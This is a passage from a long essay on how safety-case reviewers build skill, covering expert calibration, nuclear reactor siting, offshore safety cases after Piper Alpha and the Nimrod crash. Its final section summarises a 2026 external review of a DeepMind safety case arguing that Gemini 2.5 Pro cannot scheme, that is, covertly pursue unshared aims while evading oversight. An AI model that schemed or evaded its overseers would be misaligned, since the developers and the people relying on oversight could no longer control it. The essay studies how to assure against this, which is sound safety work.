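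Even experts are often overconfident when answering questions about their own subject. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) assembled 49 studies involving 516 experts, and only 133 of them passed a standard statistical test of calibration. Most panels had at least one or two who passed, so a panel's combined answer can give more weight to people whose stated uncertainty is realistic.

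To check whether the weights work, Cooke and colleagues calculated them from 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. In 42 of the 49 studies, weighted panels had a better combined score than panels in which everyone counted equally. They scored better because their ranges were narrower, although their calibration was somewhat worse.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that scores on test questions are a good guide to how well people will answer the real question. In Rae and Alexander's summary of their argument, people can do well on the test mainly because they are good at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the subject may outscore a specialist who is more accurate but overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reflect calibration rather than accuracy, and that there is no reason to think calibration would not carry over to the real question.

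The 49 studies answer only part of this objection. They show that scores on some test questions predict scores on others, but all of those questions have known answers. A volcanologist may be well calibrated about past eruptions and still be badly wrong about the chance of one in the next century. Nobody has fully settled the dispute in more than 25 years, because the method is most useful when the answer will not be known for a long time.

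Calibration alone would not make someone a good safety reviewer. If 60% of safety cases hold, a reviewer who gives every case a 60% chance of holding is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone decide which cases to approve. A test of reviewers would therefore also have to measure whether they can tell good cases from bad ones and find the flaws.

### Why the results differ

The effects of training on reviewers and forecasters are more similar than they appear, which weakens the case that training works only for forecasters because only they find out whether they were right. According to Cochrane's figures, trained reviewers missed an average of 5.75 of the nine errors in the third BMJ paper, and untrained reviewers missed 6.3. That is a reduction of about 9%, within the 6 to 11% range for forecasters. The researchers' words, "slight" for reviewers and "consistent" for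 forecasters, exaggerate the contrast, although the two measures aren't equivalent and the result for reviewers is much less certain.

Forecasting studies are also better at detecting small gains. The 743 forecasters made about 200 forecasts each, while the BMJ reviewers wrote at most three reviews each. The mentoring trial had only 46 people and depended on editors' opinions. With so few reviews, a real improvement of 10% could easily go undetected.

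Motivation may matter too. People who enter a forecasting tournament choose to compete for a score, while journal reviewers usually do unpaid work for an editor. The BMJ reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study. The length of training probably doesn't explain the difference, at least not in the obvious way, because the forecasters had less than an hour and the BMJ reviewers who attended the workshop had a full day.

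The forecasting trials didn't test the effect of feedback, because trained and untrained forecasters could both see how events turned out. The 6 to 11% gain is what training added to that feedback. Feedback may have helped trained forecasters apply the lessons, but the trials can't show whether it did. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same course and the same practice cases with planted flaws, but telling only one group what it had missed after each case. Both groups would then review new cases without help, including some with no flaws.

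## Nuclear reactors and oil platforms: the first reviewers in a new field

The people who designed this training already had reviewers and forecasters to learn from. But the regulators of American nuclear reactors in the late 1940s and of British oil platforms in the early 1990s had to decide whether systems were safe enough when hardly anyone had reviewed anything like them, so they had to find substitutes for experience.

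### Trials on paper

In June 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the country's reactors, set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee to advise it on their dangers. The first reactor had started up less than five years earlier. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, report that the physicist Edward Teller chaired the committee for six years, and that some of his friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

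The AEC relied on part-time experts from other fields. In 1953 it merged the committee with another that dealt with reactor sites, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History*. *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for a 1955 United Nations conference, lists the combined committee's 15 members, including its secretary. Their employers included universities, chemical companies, an explosives manufacturer, an insurance company and the US Weather Bureau. Someone from the Weather Bureau could predict where a radioactive cloud would drift, but nobody had yet spent a career judging reactors.

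Reviewers could also learn very little from accidents. McCullough and his co-authors explained that reactors had caused almost no serious ones, so there were hardly any statistics for estimating the risk. But they called reactors "deceptively safe", thought it lucky that no runaway reactor had killed anyone, and wanted operators to be as careful after ten years without trouble as on the first day.

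Teller thought engineers could not develop reactors by trial and error. A mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people, but a mistake with a reactor could endanger a whole city, so the trials had to be on paper. The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment that would prevent it. If members could then think of a worse plausible accident, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

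This was much like a premortem in which outsiders try to think of a worse accident than any the designers listed. The designers got quick feedback because they heard about a worse accident as soon as a committee member thought of one. But if nobody could think of one, the reason might only be that the committee shared the designers' blind spot.

The committee's first engineer told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience rather than theory, and he didn't think anyone could establish them for machines this new. He resigned after the first meeting, officially because he had too much other work. The others carried on because the AEC was going to build reactors anyway and had no experience to offer them.

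By 1951 the AEC had expanded Teller's procedure into a written report that looks a lot like a safety case. Before building a reactor, a contractor usually had to describe the design, the site and the known hazards, and give the experiments, calculations and assumptions it had used to assess those hazards. It also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release. If the design was new or raised major problems, the committee questioned the contractor in person. But the members got little practice at this, because the committee met only 20 times between 1947 and 1953.

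### A rule that needed no experience

By 1948 the committee also had a rule of thumb for how far a reactor should be from the public:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of the area the operator had to control and keep people out of, and P is the reactor's thermal power (the heat it produces) in kilowatts. To derive the rule, the committee assumed that a reactor with no containment building would release half its fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and the time people would need to get away. Someone at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose.

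| Thermal power | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kW | 0.3 miles | 0.3 square miles |
| 10,000 kW | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 3,000,000 kW | 17 miles | 940 square miles |

The last row is roughly a power station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

A reviewer could apply this distance rule while knowing almost nothing about how the reactor worked. Even if the designers were wrong about the valves, the control rods or the skill of the operators, the distance would give much the same protection. The rule could therefore substitute for experience, though reviewers still needed some judgment. The committee also wanted to keep large towns and important industries out of a wider zone around the site, but it found no formula for that zone because too much depended on the type of reactor, the local weather and the ground.

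The distance rule became impractical when electricity companies wanted to build near their customers. In the early 1950s General Electric's engineers enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell, and most later designs also had a containment building. Reviewers began to accept shorter distances. In 1959 the AEC's staff proposed a radius of a quarter of a mile for reactors of less than 100 megawatts. The old formula required about 3 miles for a reactor just under that limit. The shorter distance made sense only if the building would hold in an accident, and reviewers had to understand the reactor to judge whether it would.

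The AEC's commissioners then began to worry about consistency. In 1958 they asked the committee to compare a site it had just endorsed, at Elk River in Minnesota, with three that had already been reviewed. A subcommittee looked at several recent evaluations and found them generally consistent, but it was checking its own committee's work without a written standard.

The request also prompted one member to point out that the committee always assumed the worst credible accident would happen and had never discussed how likely it was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the early approach to reactor safety as conservative and qualitative. In one Elk River scenario, 25 people would receive a very high radiation dose to the thyroid. The members discussed whether that was acceptable but reached no conclusion.

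When the AEC published its proposed distances in 1959, the industry objected that any figure would be hard to change later, and the AEC withdrew them. It didn't adopt a siting rule until 1962, and that rule was an interim measure. By then reviewers had been working for 15 years, mostly judging one site at a time.

### The Fermi reactor

The committee's hardest case began in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a private group, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, near Detroit and Toledo. The company named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, meant to produce at least as much nuclear fuel as it used. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

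The only similar reactor with an operating record was a small experimental breeder in Idaho, and that record was worrying. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows as the core gets hotter, so the reactor partly regulates itself. In the Idaho reactor, heat could speed the reaction up under some conditions. Scientists were investigating this in November 1955 when an operator misunderstood a signal and started a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. The chief scientist noticed and triggered the fast one. The incident lasted two seconds, but part of the core melted. Analysts later traced the problem to fuel rods that had bent in the heat.

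In June 1956 the committee told the AEC that the Fermi design went further beyond existing knowledge than any other industrial proposal of similar power. The committee objected that it had too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site, though it had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe. Members wanted proof that the reactor could not speed up as the Idaho reactor had, and evidence that the containment would survive if the core melted and the fuel collected in a way that restarted the chain reaction. They also wanted results from a larger experimental breeder that the AEC had not yet built.

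All the members agreed to this letter, but they differed widely in how confident they were that the proposed experiments would provide the missing assurance. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on the reactor, was about 95% confident, and he said some of his colleagues were only 50% confident. They had the same documents and had questioned the same engineers, so the evidence alone could not explain the gap.

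Brooks thought the most serious problem was that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them from details that look trivial, and no list of experiments could cover them. Only a prototype would help to reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. This doubt was unusually general because it named no particular fault, so a developer couldn't refute it. Brooks admitted that it probably applied to every industrial reactor programme.

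The AEC's staff saw the same problems as the committee but were more optimistic about solving them in time. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, which let the company build the reactor but not operate it until the AEC was satisfied that it was safe. The committee's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, didn't think the commissioners had gone against its advice, and called the result "temporarily a happy solution".

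Brooks had good reason to like the conditional permit. The committee had described the doubts and the commissioners had decided how much doubt to accept, which is how he thought they should divide the work. But the AEC was also supposed to promote nuclear power. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The company had already spent $8 million. A conditional permit gives reviewers time to get more evidence, but it also lets the developer spend more money, which makes a later refusal harder.

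In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the Fermi reactor's core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. This one event, ten years later, was poor feedback even on the reviewers' most famous doubts. It fits Brooks's warning about trivial details better than the committee's specific worry about the chain reaction speeding up. Following the committee's advice might not have prevented the accident, because a prototype would have revealed the problem only if it had a similar plate that also came loose. The accident also didn't show whether the containment would have survived the much worse meltdown that the committee had in mind.

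The dispute had a clearer effect on how the committee worked. The AEC had tried to keep the June letter confidential, which angered members of Congress. In 1957 Congress gave the committee a legal basis, made its reports public and required a hearing on each reactor. It rejected an amendment that would have stopped the AEC from licensing a reactor after an adverse report. Later reviewers could read their predecessors' reasoning, but they could not learn from the reports which judgments had been right.

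### Piper Alpha and the new inspectors

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, which published its report on 12 November 1990. According to Barrell (1992), the government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations. One was to give sole responsibility for offshore safety to a new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The division would have its own specialist inspectors.

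Regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every fixed platform and mobile rig in British waters. The case had to show that the operator managed safety adequately and would reduce the risk of major accidents as far as reasonably practicable. Operators had until 30 November 1993 to submit cases for existing installations. Two years after that, running an installation without an accepted case would become illegal.

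HSE already had a model for the safety case. Mansfield (1992) explains that Cullen wanted the requirements to broadly follow a 1984 regulation for hazardous industrial sites on land, such as chemical plants. These sites can also have large fires and explosions, so some of the methods for analysing them would work offshore, although workers on land, unlike those on a platform, can usually leave by road.

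Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, reports that 533 people applied in the new division's first recruitment round for specialists. By January 1992, according to Hansard (1992), 38 operational inspectors had also moved from the Department of Energy, which had previously made offshore safety rules. They presumably knew the platforms well, but the old rules mostly prescribed what operators had to do, and checking whether an operator has followed a rule is different from judging whether its argument is sound.

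An MP asked how many staff years it would take to train the new inspectors. The minister gave no figure and said the training would depend on how many people HSE recruited and on their background and experience. This was a sensible answer for a group that might include both chemical engineers and former offshore inspectors, but the minister did not say how any of them would learn to assess a safety case.

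HSE's assessors learned partly by assessing real safety cases. HSE and the industry agreed on 61 priority cases, called exemplars, with at least one from each North Sea operator. *U. K. pressing campaign to improve offshore safety* says that operators would use HSE's comments on these to improve their other cases, while HSE would get practice assessing different types. Unlike the BMJ's test papers, the exemplars had no known answers. If the assessors overlooked a hazard in one, operators could take their silence as approval and leave the same hazard out of the next case.

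### More than 200 cases in two years

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) received 216 safety cases for existing installations by the 1993 deadline, according to its report *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE's assessors therefore saw far more cases in two years than Teller's committee could have seen in its 20 meetings.

HSE's assessors worked to a written procedure, which HSE drew up after discussions with the industry's employers. An assessor with a concern usually discussed it informally with the operator, then sent a formal note if necessary. The most serious notes covered problems that the operator had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and the next level covered problems that might prevent acceptance. Senior managers decided whether to accept the case after a case manager made a recommendation. HSE kept records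 of each assessment and revised the procedure so that later assessments would benefit from earlier ones.

By the end of March 1995 the assessors had sent 13 notes of the most serious kind and 575 of the second most serious. Some led to substantial changes. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain after HSE said the owner had not shown that the risks were tolerable. On two other rigs, of different types, assessors found that the equipment for separating gas from drilling mud did not meet British standards. An assessor who has seen that fault once can look for it on every later rig, but learning from earlier cases in this way is much harder when each case covers a new kind of machine.

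The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also published its criteria, the *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, which it has since revised. Both operators and assessors can read them. A new assessor can learn what a safety case should contain, and an operator can object if an assessor asks for something else. Such principles still leave a lot to judgment. HSE's own evaluation listed several points on which the industry needed more guidance, including how much numerical risk analysis was enough.

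The work went slowly at first. By the end of May 1995, with six months left, HSE had accepted 102 of the original 216 cases, according to Hansard (1995). To finish in time, it would have had to accept about 19 a month, compared with fewer than six a month over the previous year and a half. In December, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. OPERATORS COMPLETE SAFETY IMPROVEMENTS* (1995) reported the industry association's announcement that operators had finished their safety improvements on all 219 installations before the deadline. The 219 was the industry's count of installations with completed improvements, not HSE's count of accepted cases.

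If HSE did accept nearly all of them in time, it must have sped up a great deal. Practice could explain some of this, and many cases were probably well advanced by May. But the numbers would be the same if assessors had become less thorough as the deadline approached.

### How good were the assessments?

HSE's interim evaluation contains a lot of information about the assessors' work but little evidence of whether their decisions were right. In a small sample of cases, about 45% of the formal notes concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and 15% management. Only about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, while 45% made the operator clarify its argument and 45% made it supply more information.

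These figures could mean that the assessors spent most of their time on harmless gaps, or that most platforms were safer than their paperwork showed. HSE thought the assessments might do as much good indirectly, because operators who expect close questioning write the case more carefully. The figures don't show what the assessors missed, or whether a second assessor would have raised the same concerns. HSE could have tested consistency with little extra work by having two teams assess the same few cases.

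HSE also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for more than four-fifths of the reduction. However, the figures came from the cases that HSE was assessing, so they aren't an independent check on its judgment. HSE acknowledged that the improvements had other causes too, including changes that companies had begun after Piper Alpha.

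Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed the industry for HSE. Of about 1,100 offshore workers who returned questionnaires, 72% said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident about how companies were managing the risks. Managers at 21 companies mostly supported safety cases but complained about the paperwork. Many found numerical risk analysis useful for ranking dangers and planning maintenance, but some doubted its estimates of the total number of deaths. This fits Rae and Alexander's conclusion that experts are more reliable on particular mechanisms than on overall risk. But the survey can't show whether the assessors deserved the workers' confidence.

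HSE's assessors had trouble with timing as well. Operators also had to submit a case for each new installation while they were still designing it. By March 1995 they had submitted 13 of these, some too late for HSE's comments to have much effect on the project. HSE attributed the late submissions partly to the level of detail, because an operator can describe a design in detail only after settling most of it. The AEC had faced a similar problem with the Fermi reactor, where it had to either decide early with little evidence or wait until changes would be expensive.

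### What depended on slow change

Of these substitutes, the distance rule depended least on a stable technology. A reviewer needed to know only the reactor's power, and could apply the rule to an unfamiliar design as long as its worst release stayed within the committee's assumptions. But the rule required empty land, and it failed when reactors became large and their owners wanted them near cities.

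Teller's worst-accident procedure can also be used from the first day of a new field, because it requires imagination rather than a track record. But participants must be able to tell a plausible accident from a fanciful one, which takes some knowledge of how the machine behaves. For the Fermi reactor, that knowledge was still changing while the committee deliberated.

Experts from other fields help most with the parts of a new system that resemble something old. The steel vessel that holds a reactor's core, for example, resembles boilers and other pressure vessels. People had been using those for more than 150 years, and a long series of explosions had shown what goes wrong. American mechanical engineers began work on a common standard in 1911 and published it in 1915. Even with all that experience, they took from 1955 to 1963 to adapt it for reactors, as Mazuzan and Walker recount. For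 the rest of the reactor, AEC officials repeatedly told Congress that designs were changing too fast for anyone to write detailed standards.

Some written procedures go out of date faster than others. An instruction to raise concerns informally before sending a formal note would work for almost any technology. A minimum distance or a required thickness of steel applies only while designs stay roughly the same, which is why the nuclear industry resisted fixed figures in 1959.

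Reviewers' ability to learn from many cases probably depends most on the technology changing slowly. HSE's assessors could apply lessons from one platform to the next because the installations had a lot in common. One company complained about having to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. A platform they assessed in 1993 had also changed little by 1995, apart from repairs. In the 1950s, nearly every power reactor the AEC reviewed had a different design with its own problems, so its reviewers learned less from each review that they could use in the next.

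This advantage had limits even offshore. Managers of drilling companies told the Aberdeen researchers that the rules suited production platforms like Piper Alpha and covered many hazards that did not arise on drilling rigs. HSE also expected that companies would design new installations faster and buy more of them off the shelf, which would leave its assessors less time to influence a design.

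## Nimrod: a review that did not challenge the safety case

After 1995 nobody could legally run an oil platform in British waters until HSE had accepted its safety case. British military equipment had no outside regulator with that power. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) tried to fill the gap with a new kind of reviewer, the independent safety assessor. Other industries later wrote down what these assessors should be able to do. But the independent adviser on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft endorsed the manufacturer's work without reading its reports. In 2006 a Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

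### The independent safety assessor

The 1991 defence standard that introduced the role had two main authors, Peter Froome and Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard. Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, says they based the role on their experience at Britain's state electricity generator during the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The generator had a health and safety department that scrutinised safety and did not answer to the people running the power stations.

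Late in the drafting, a steering committee changed the title from "assessor" to "auditor", which has caused confusion ever since. A traditional auditor checks whether a project followed its plans and procedures. Froome argues that a safety reviewer also has to judge the equipment, because safety is a property of the equipment rather than of the process that produced it. On this view, most of the job is reading documents critically and checking them with separate analyses.

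The project team usually hires the assessor, remains responsible for safety and can overrule the assessor's advice. Froome acknowledges that an assessor may hesitate to pursue a problem if the project resents the scrutiny. He says a searching review should help an assessor's career rather than damage it, but this is difficult to arrange.

### What counts as competence

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), which the Institution of Engineering and Technology publishes, divides competence into three types:

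- Technical competence covers methods of safety analysis, principles for accepting risk, auditing and report writing.
- Behavioural competence includes making judgments, interviewing people, resisting improper influence and noticing when independence is under threat.
- Knowledge covers the technology and its setting, the relevant laws and standards, and related fields such as software and human factors.

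The framework also uses three levels from older guidelines. A supervised practitioner works under someone else, a practitioner can work alone, and an expert knows how systems have failed and can handle new situations.

Assessors can support a claim to competence with projects on a CV, training records, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers, and work on standards or committees. Under the framework, training is a useful indicator but is not sufficient on its own. Lead assessors usually also need a set number of years' experience or a qualification such as Chartered Engineer.

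Most of this evidence shows what people have done rather than how well they did it. A CV can list 20 safety cases without showing what the assessor missed in them. The framework doesn't require candidates to review a case with known flaws, as the BMJ did with its reviewers, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether assessors who meet it find more flaws than engineers who don't. Sandom (2015), in *Competence Considerations for Systems Safety*, argues that no safety claim is valid without evidence that the people involved are competent. If so, reviewers should examine that evidence as critically as any other. Few would accept a monitor just because other companies had installed it, and a list of an assessor's past jobs is similar evidence.

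The framework also notes that customers don't usually specify behavioural competence when they hire an assessor. They might therefore check that an assessor understands risk analysis but not whether the assessor is willing to give bad news. The ISA Working Group first issued the framework on 22 October 2009, six days before the government published the Nimrod Review, which described what can happen when an adviser doesn't challenge a safety case.

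### Fuel beside a hot pipe

The report was *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. The government had asked him to investigate the broader causes of the loss of Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air when a fire broke out in the lower fuselage, where the crew couldn't reach it.

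Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. He had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but the source of the fuel is less certain because investigators had to leave the crash site early under threat from enemy forces, and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

The manufacturers had created the hazard in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that used its hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, fuel could escape from a valve when a tank was too full, run back along the outside of the fuselage, and pass through joints and seals into the compartment containing the duct. The valve and the duct may both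 have been working as designed, so a reviewer who looked only for parts that might break could have missed the danger.

### How the safety case treated the fire risk

Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

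BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk category. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not.

The safety case also contained simple factual errors about the fire risk. The table below draws on the Military Aviation Authority's list, and its last column suggests who could most easily have noticed each error.

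| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The area had a system to detect and suppress fires | It had neither | Anyone who inspected the area |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout flights | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none | Maintenance staff |
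| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight | Maintenance staff, or anyone who saw the leak records |

A reviewer could have checked the last claim with simple arithmetic. If the figure was a rate for a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly continuously to produce one leak a fortnight. If it was a rate for each coupling, the gap would have been smaller, but the reviewer would still have had good reason to ask about it.

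A reviewer would have found it much harder to notice what was missing. The safety case did not mention that fuel from the overflow valve could reach the duct, although crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage.

### Endorsed without reading

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the key meeting, and failed to ask any intelligent questions. It later endorsed the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role.

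The project team could have caught the problem, but it did not read the reports carefully either, and it had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

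### Why nobody challenged it

Lack of skill doesn't explain the endorsement very well. Even a reviewer in their first week could have looked at the reports and asked why so many hazards were still open. Skill would have mattered more in analysing those hazards. A careful newcomer might have sent H73 back for more work but never thought of fuel running along the outside of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave believed that proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the accident. He may be right, but he was writing after the accident had shown which hazard to look for.

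Lack of time explains a superficial review better than it explains a failure to read the reports at all. The safety case took about four years, and asking how many hazards are still open takes only a minute. Time and money were short, however. The MOD went through years of reorganisation after 1998, and its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. BAE Systems rushed its work and cut corners.

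Commercial pressure is harder to assess. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems and so formally independent, but it was advising a project team that presumably wanted the safety case finished. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and recommended changing the relationships among the three organisations. An adviser who fears losing a customer may behave like one who doesn't take the job seriously, so QinetiQ's compliance alone doesn't prove that commercial pressure caused it.

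The best explanation is probably that people in all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case would then have seemed like paperwork about something everyone already knew, and they would have had little reason to read the reports, especially when they were busy.

The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. Most of the 30 years therefore provided little information about the danger of refuelling in the air near a hot duct. In November 2004 a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

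Similar criticism had come up earlier, in the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen, who also led the Piper Alpha inquiry, that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In the passage Haddon-Cave quotes, the inspector suggested that auditors might lack skill, but might also believe their job was only to check compliance.

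Training can't fix a role in which nobody expects the reviewer to challenge anything. A course might have taught QinetiQ's staff to recognise weak evidence, but that would have helped only if they had read the reports. This is one accident, so it can't show how often trained reviewers fail to object. Training can still help, because a reviewer who does read the reports needs skill to notice what is missing from them.

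Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD write its own safety cases, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and call the documents "Risk Cases". The MOD created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate its aircraft. Years later, the MAA reported that people still didn't properly understand how to develop or use a safety case. Too many were stores of evidence with no argument connecting it. Defence Equipment & Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published in September 2026, describes independent scrutiny and professional challenge as part of daily work, but this is the organisation's view of itself.

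### Do safety cases encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases themselves are part of the problem. She criticised them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued there that making a case for safety invites confirmation bias in both authors and reviewers, leading them to favour evidence for what they already believe. She also objected that safety cases require an impractical amount of expertise from regulators, and preferred detailed rules based on past experience.

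Others share part of this concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because they were written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. But he still considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

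Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists but doubt that safety cases are especially prone to it. One engineer on the mailing list replied that the bias affects every form of regulation. Peter Ladkin, another participant, asked why it wasn't rampant among the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. Neither reply included data.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project. They take confirmation bias more seriously, and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson disputes her claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher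 accident rates. Such a comparison would prove little anyway, because governments may be more likely to require safety cases in industries that are already dangerous.

Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case's authors can be biased, but poor evidence that the safety case biases its reviewers. QinetiQ's staff hadn't read the reports, so they can't have been persuaded by them, and people believed the aircraft was safe before anyone wrote the safety case. A detailed rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could meet a hot duct might have exposed the problem if someone had inspected the aircraft. But such rules depend on experience with similar machines, which the first reactor reviewers didn't have.

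### Experiments on people who review safety arguments

Giving reviewers safety cases with known flaws could test whether they can learn to resist this bias, but nobody seems to have published a controlled study that does this. The closest work analysed safety cases rather than reviewers. In an early version of their study, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies, which followed common themes. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, then listed fallacies for developers to avoid and reviewers to look for.

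An instructor could easily build a course around that list, but the study didn't test whether people who know it find more flaws. The list also wouldn't have helped much with the Nimrod errors in the table, because they were mistakes of fact rather than logic. A fire suppression system would have reduced the risk, but the aircraft didn't have one there. Reviewers who assume the supporting claims are true while they test the logic, as Holloway and Wasson advise, have to remember to check those claims afterward.

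An experiment could test the effects of training and expectations together. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of engineers to a course on reviewing, then ask everyone to review the same two safety cases, one sound and one with planted flaws. They would tell half of the trained engineers and half of the untrained ones that the cases were ready for approval and only needed confirmation, and tell the rest that their job was to find reasons to reject them. If the course helped only the engineers who were looking for reasons to reject, an organisation would need to change what it asks of reviewers before paying for more training.

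## The 2026 outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but in 2026 a team reviewed a frontier AI safety case, looking for reasons to reject it. All six members had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, and their combined expertise covered safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing. Some had never worked on a safety case. They followed a structured method and described each step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April. Their account gives some idea of what capable newcomers can do after a little study.

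### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the safety case in a May 2025 research paper on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming because it lacked situational awareness and stealth, both of which it would need. Situational awareness includes knowing and using facts about its own deployment, and stealth is the ability to act without its overseers noticing. In their view, ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees. They concluded from five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness that the model had neither ability, though lacking one would have been enough for their argument.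 They listed several reasons the case might fail themselves, such as the speed at which models act, but expected it to hold for immediate successors over the next four months.

### A method that looks for doubts

The review team used Assurance 2.0, a framework for writing and examining safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly to counter confirmation bias. Robin Bloomfield, who helped write the 1991 defence standard on independent safety assessors, is also one of the review's seven authors.

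Under this framework, supporting claims should guarantee the claim above them. If they don't, the author has to add the missing claim. In the invented case of the company's AI agent, getting from "the agent leaks nothing" to "the agent is safe" would need the claim that leaks are the only hazard, which anyone can see is false once it is written down.

The framework also calls for a thorough search for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the safety case's author to refute each one or record it as a remaining risk. A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a structured argument against the safety case's conclusion. The search ends when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, though reviewers must judge which doubts are credible.

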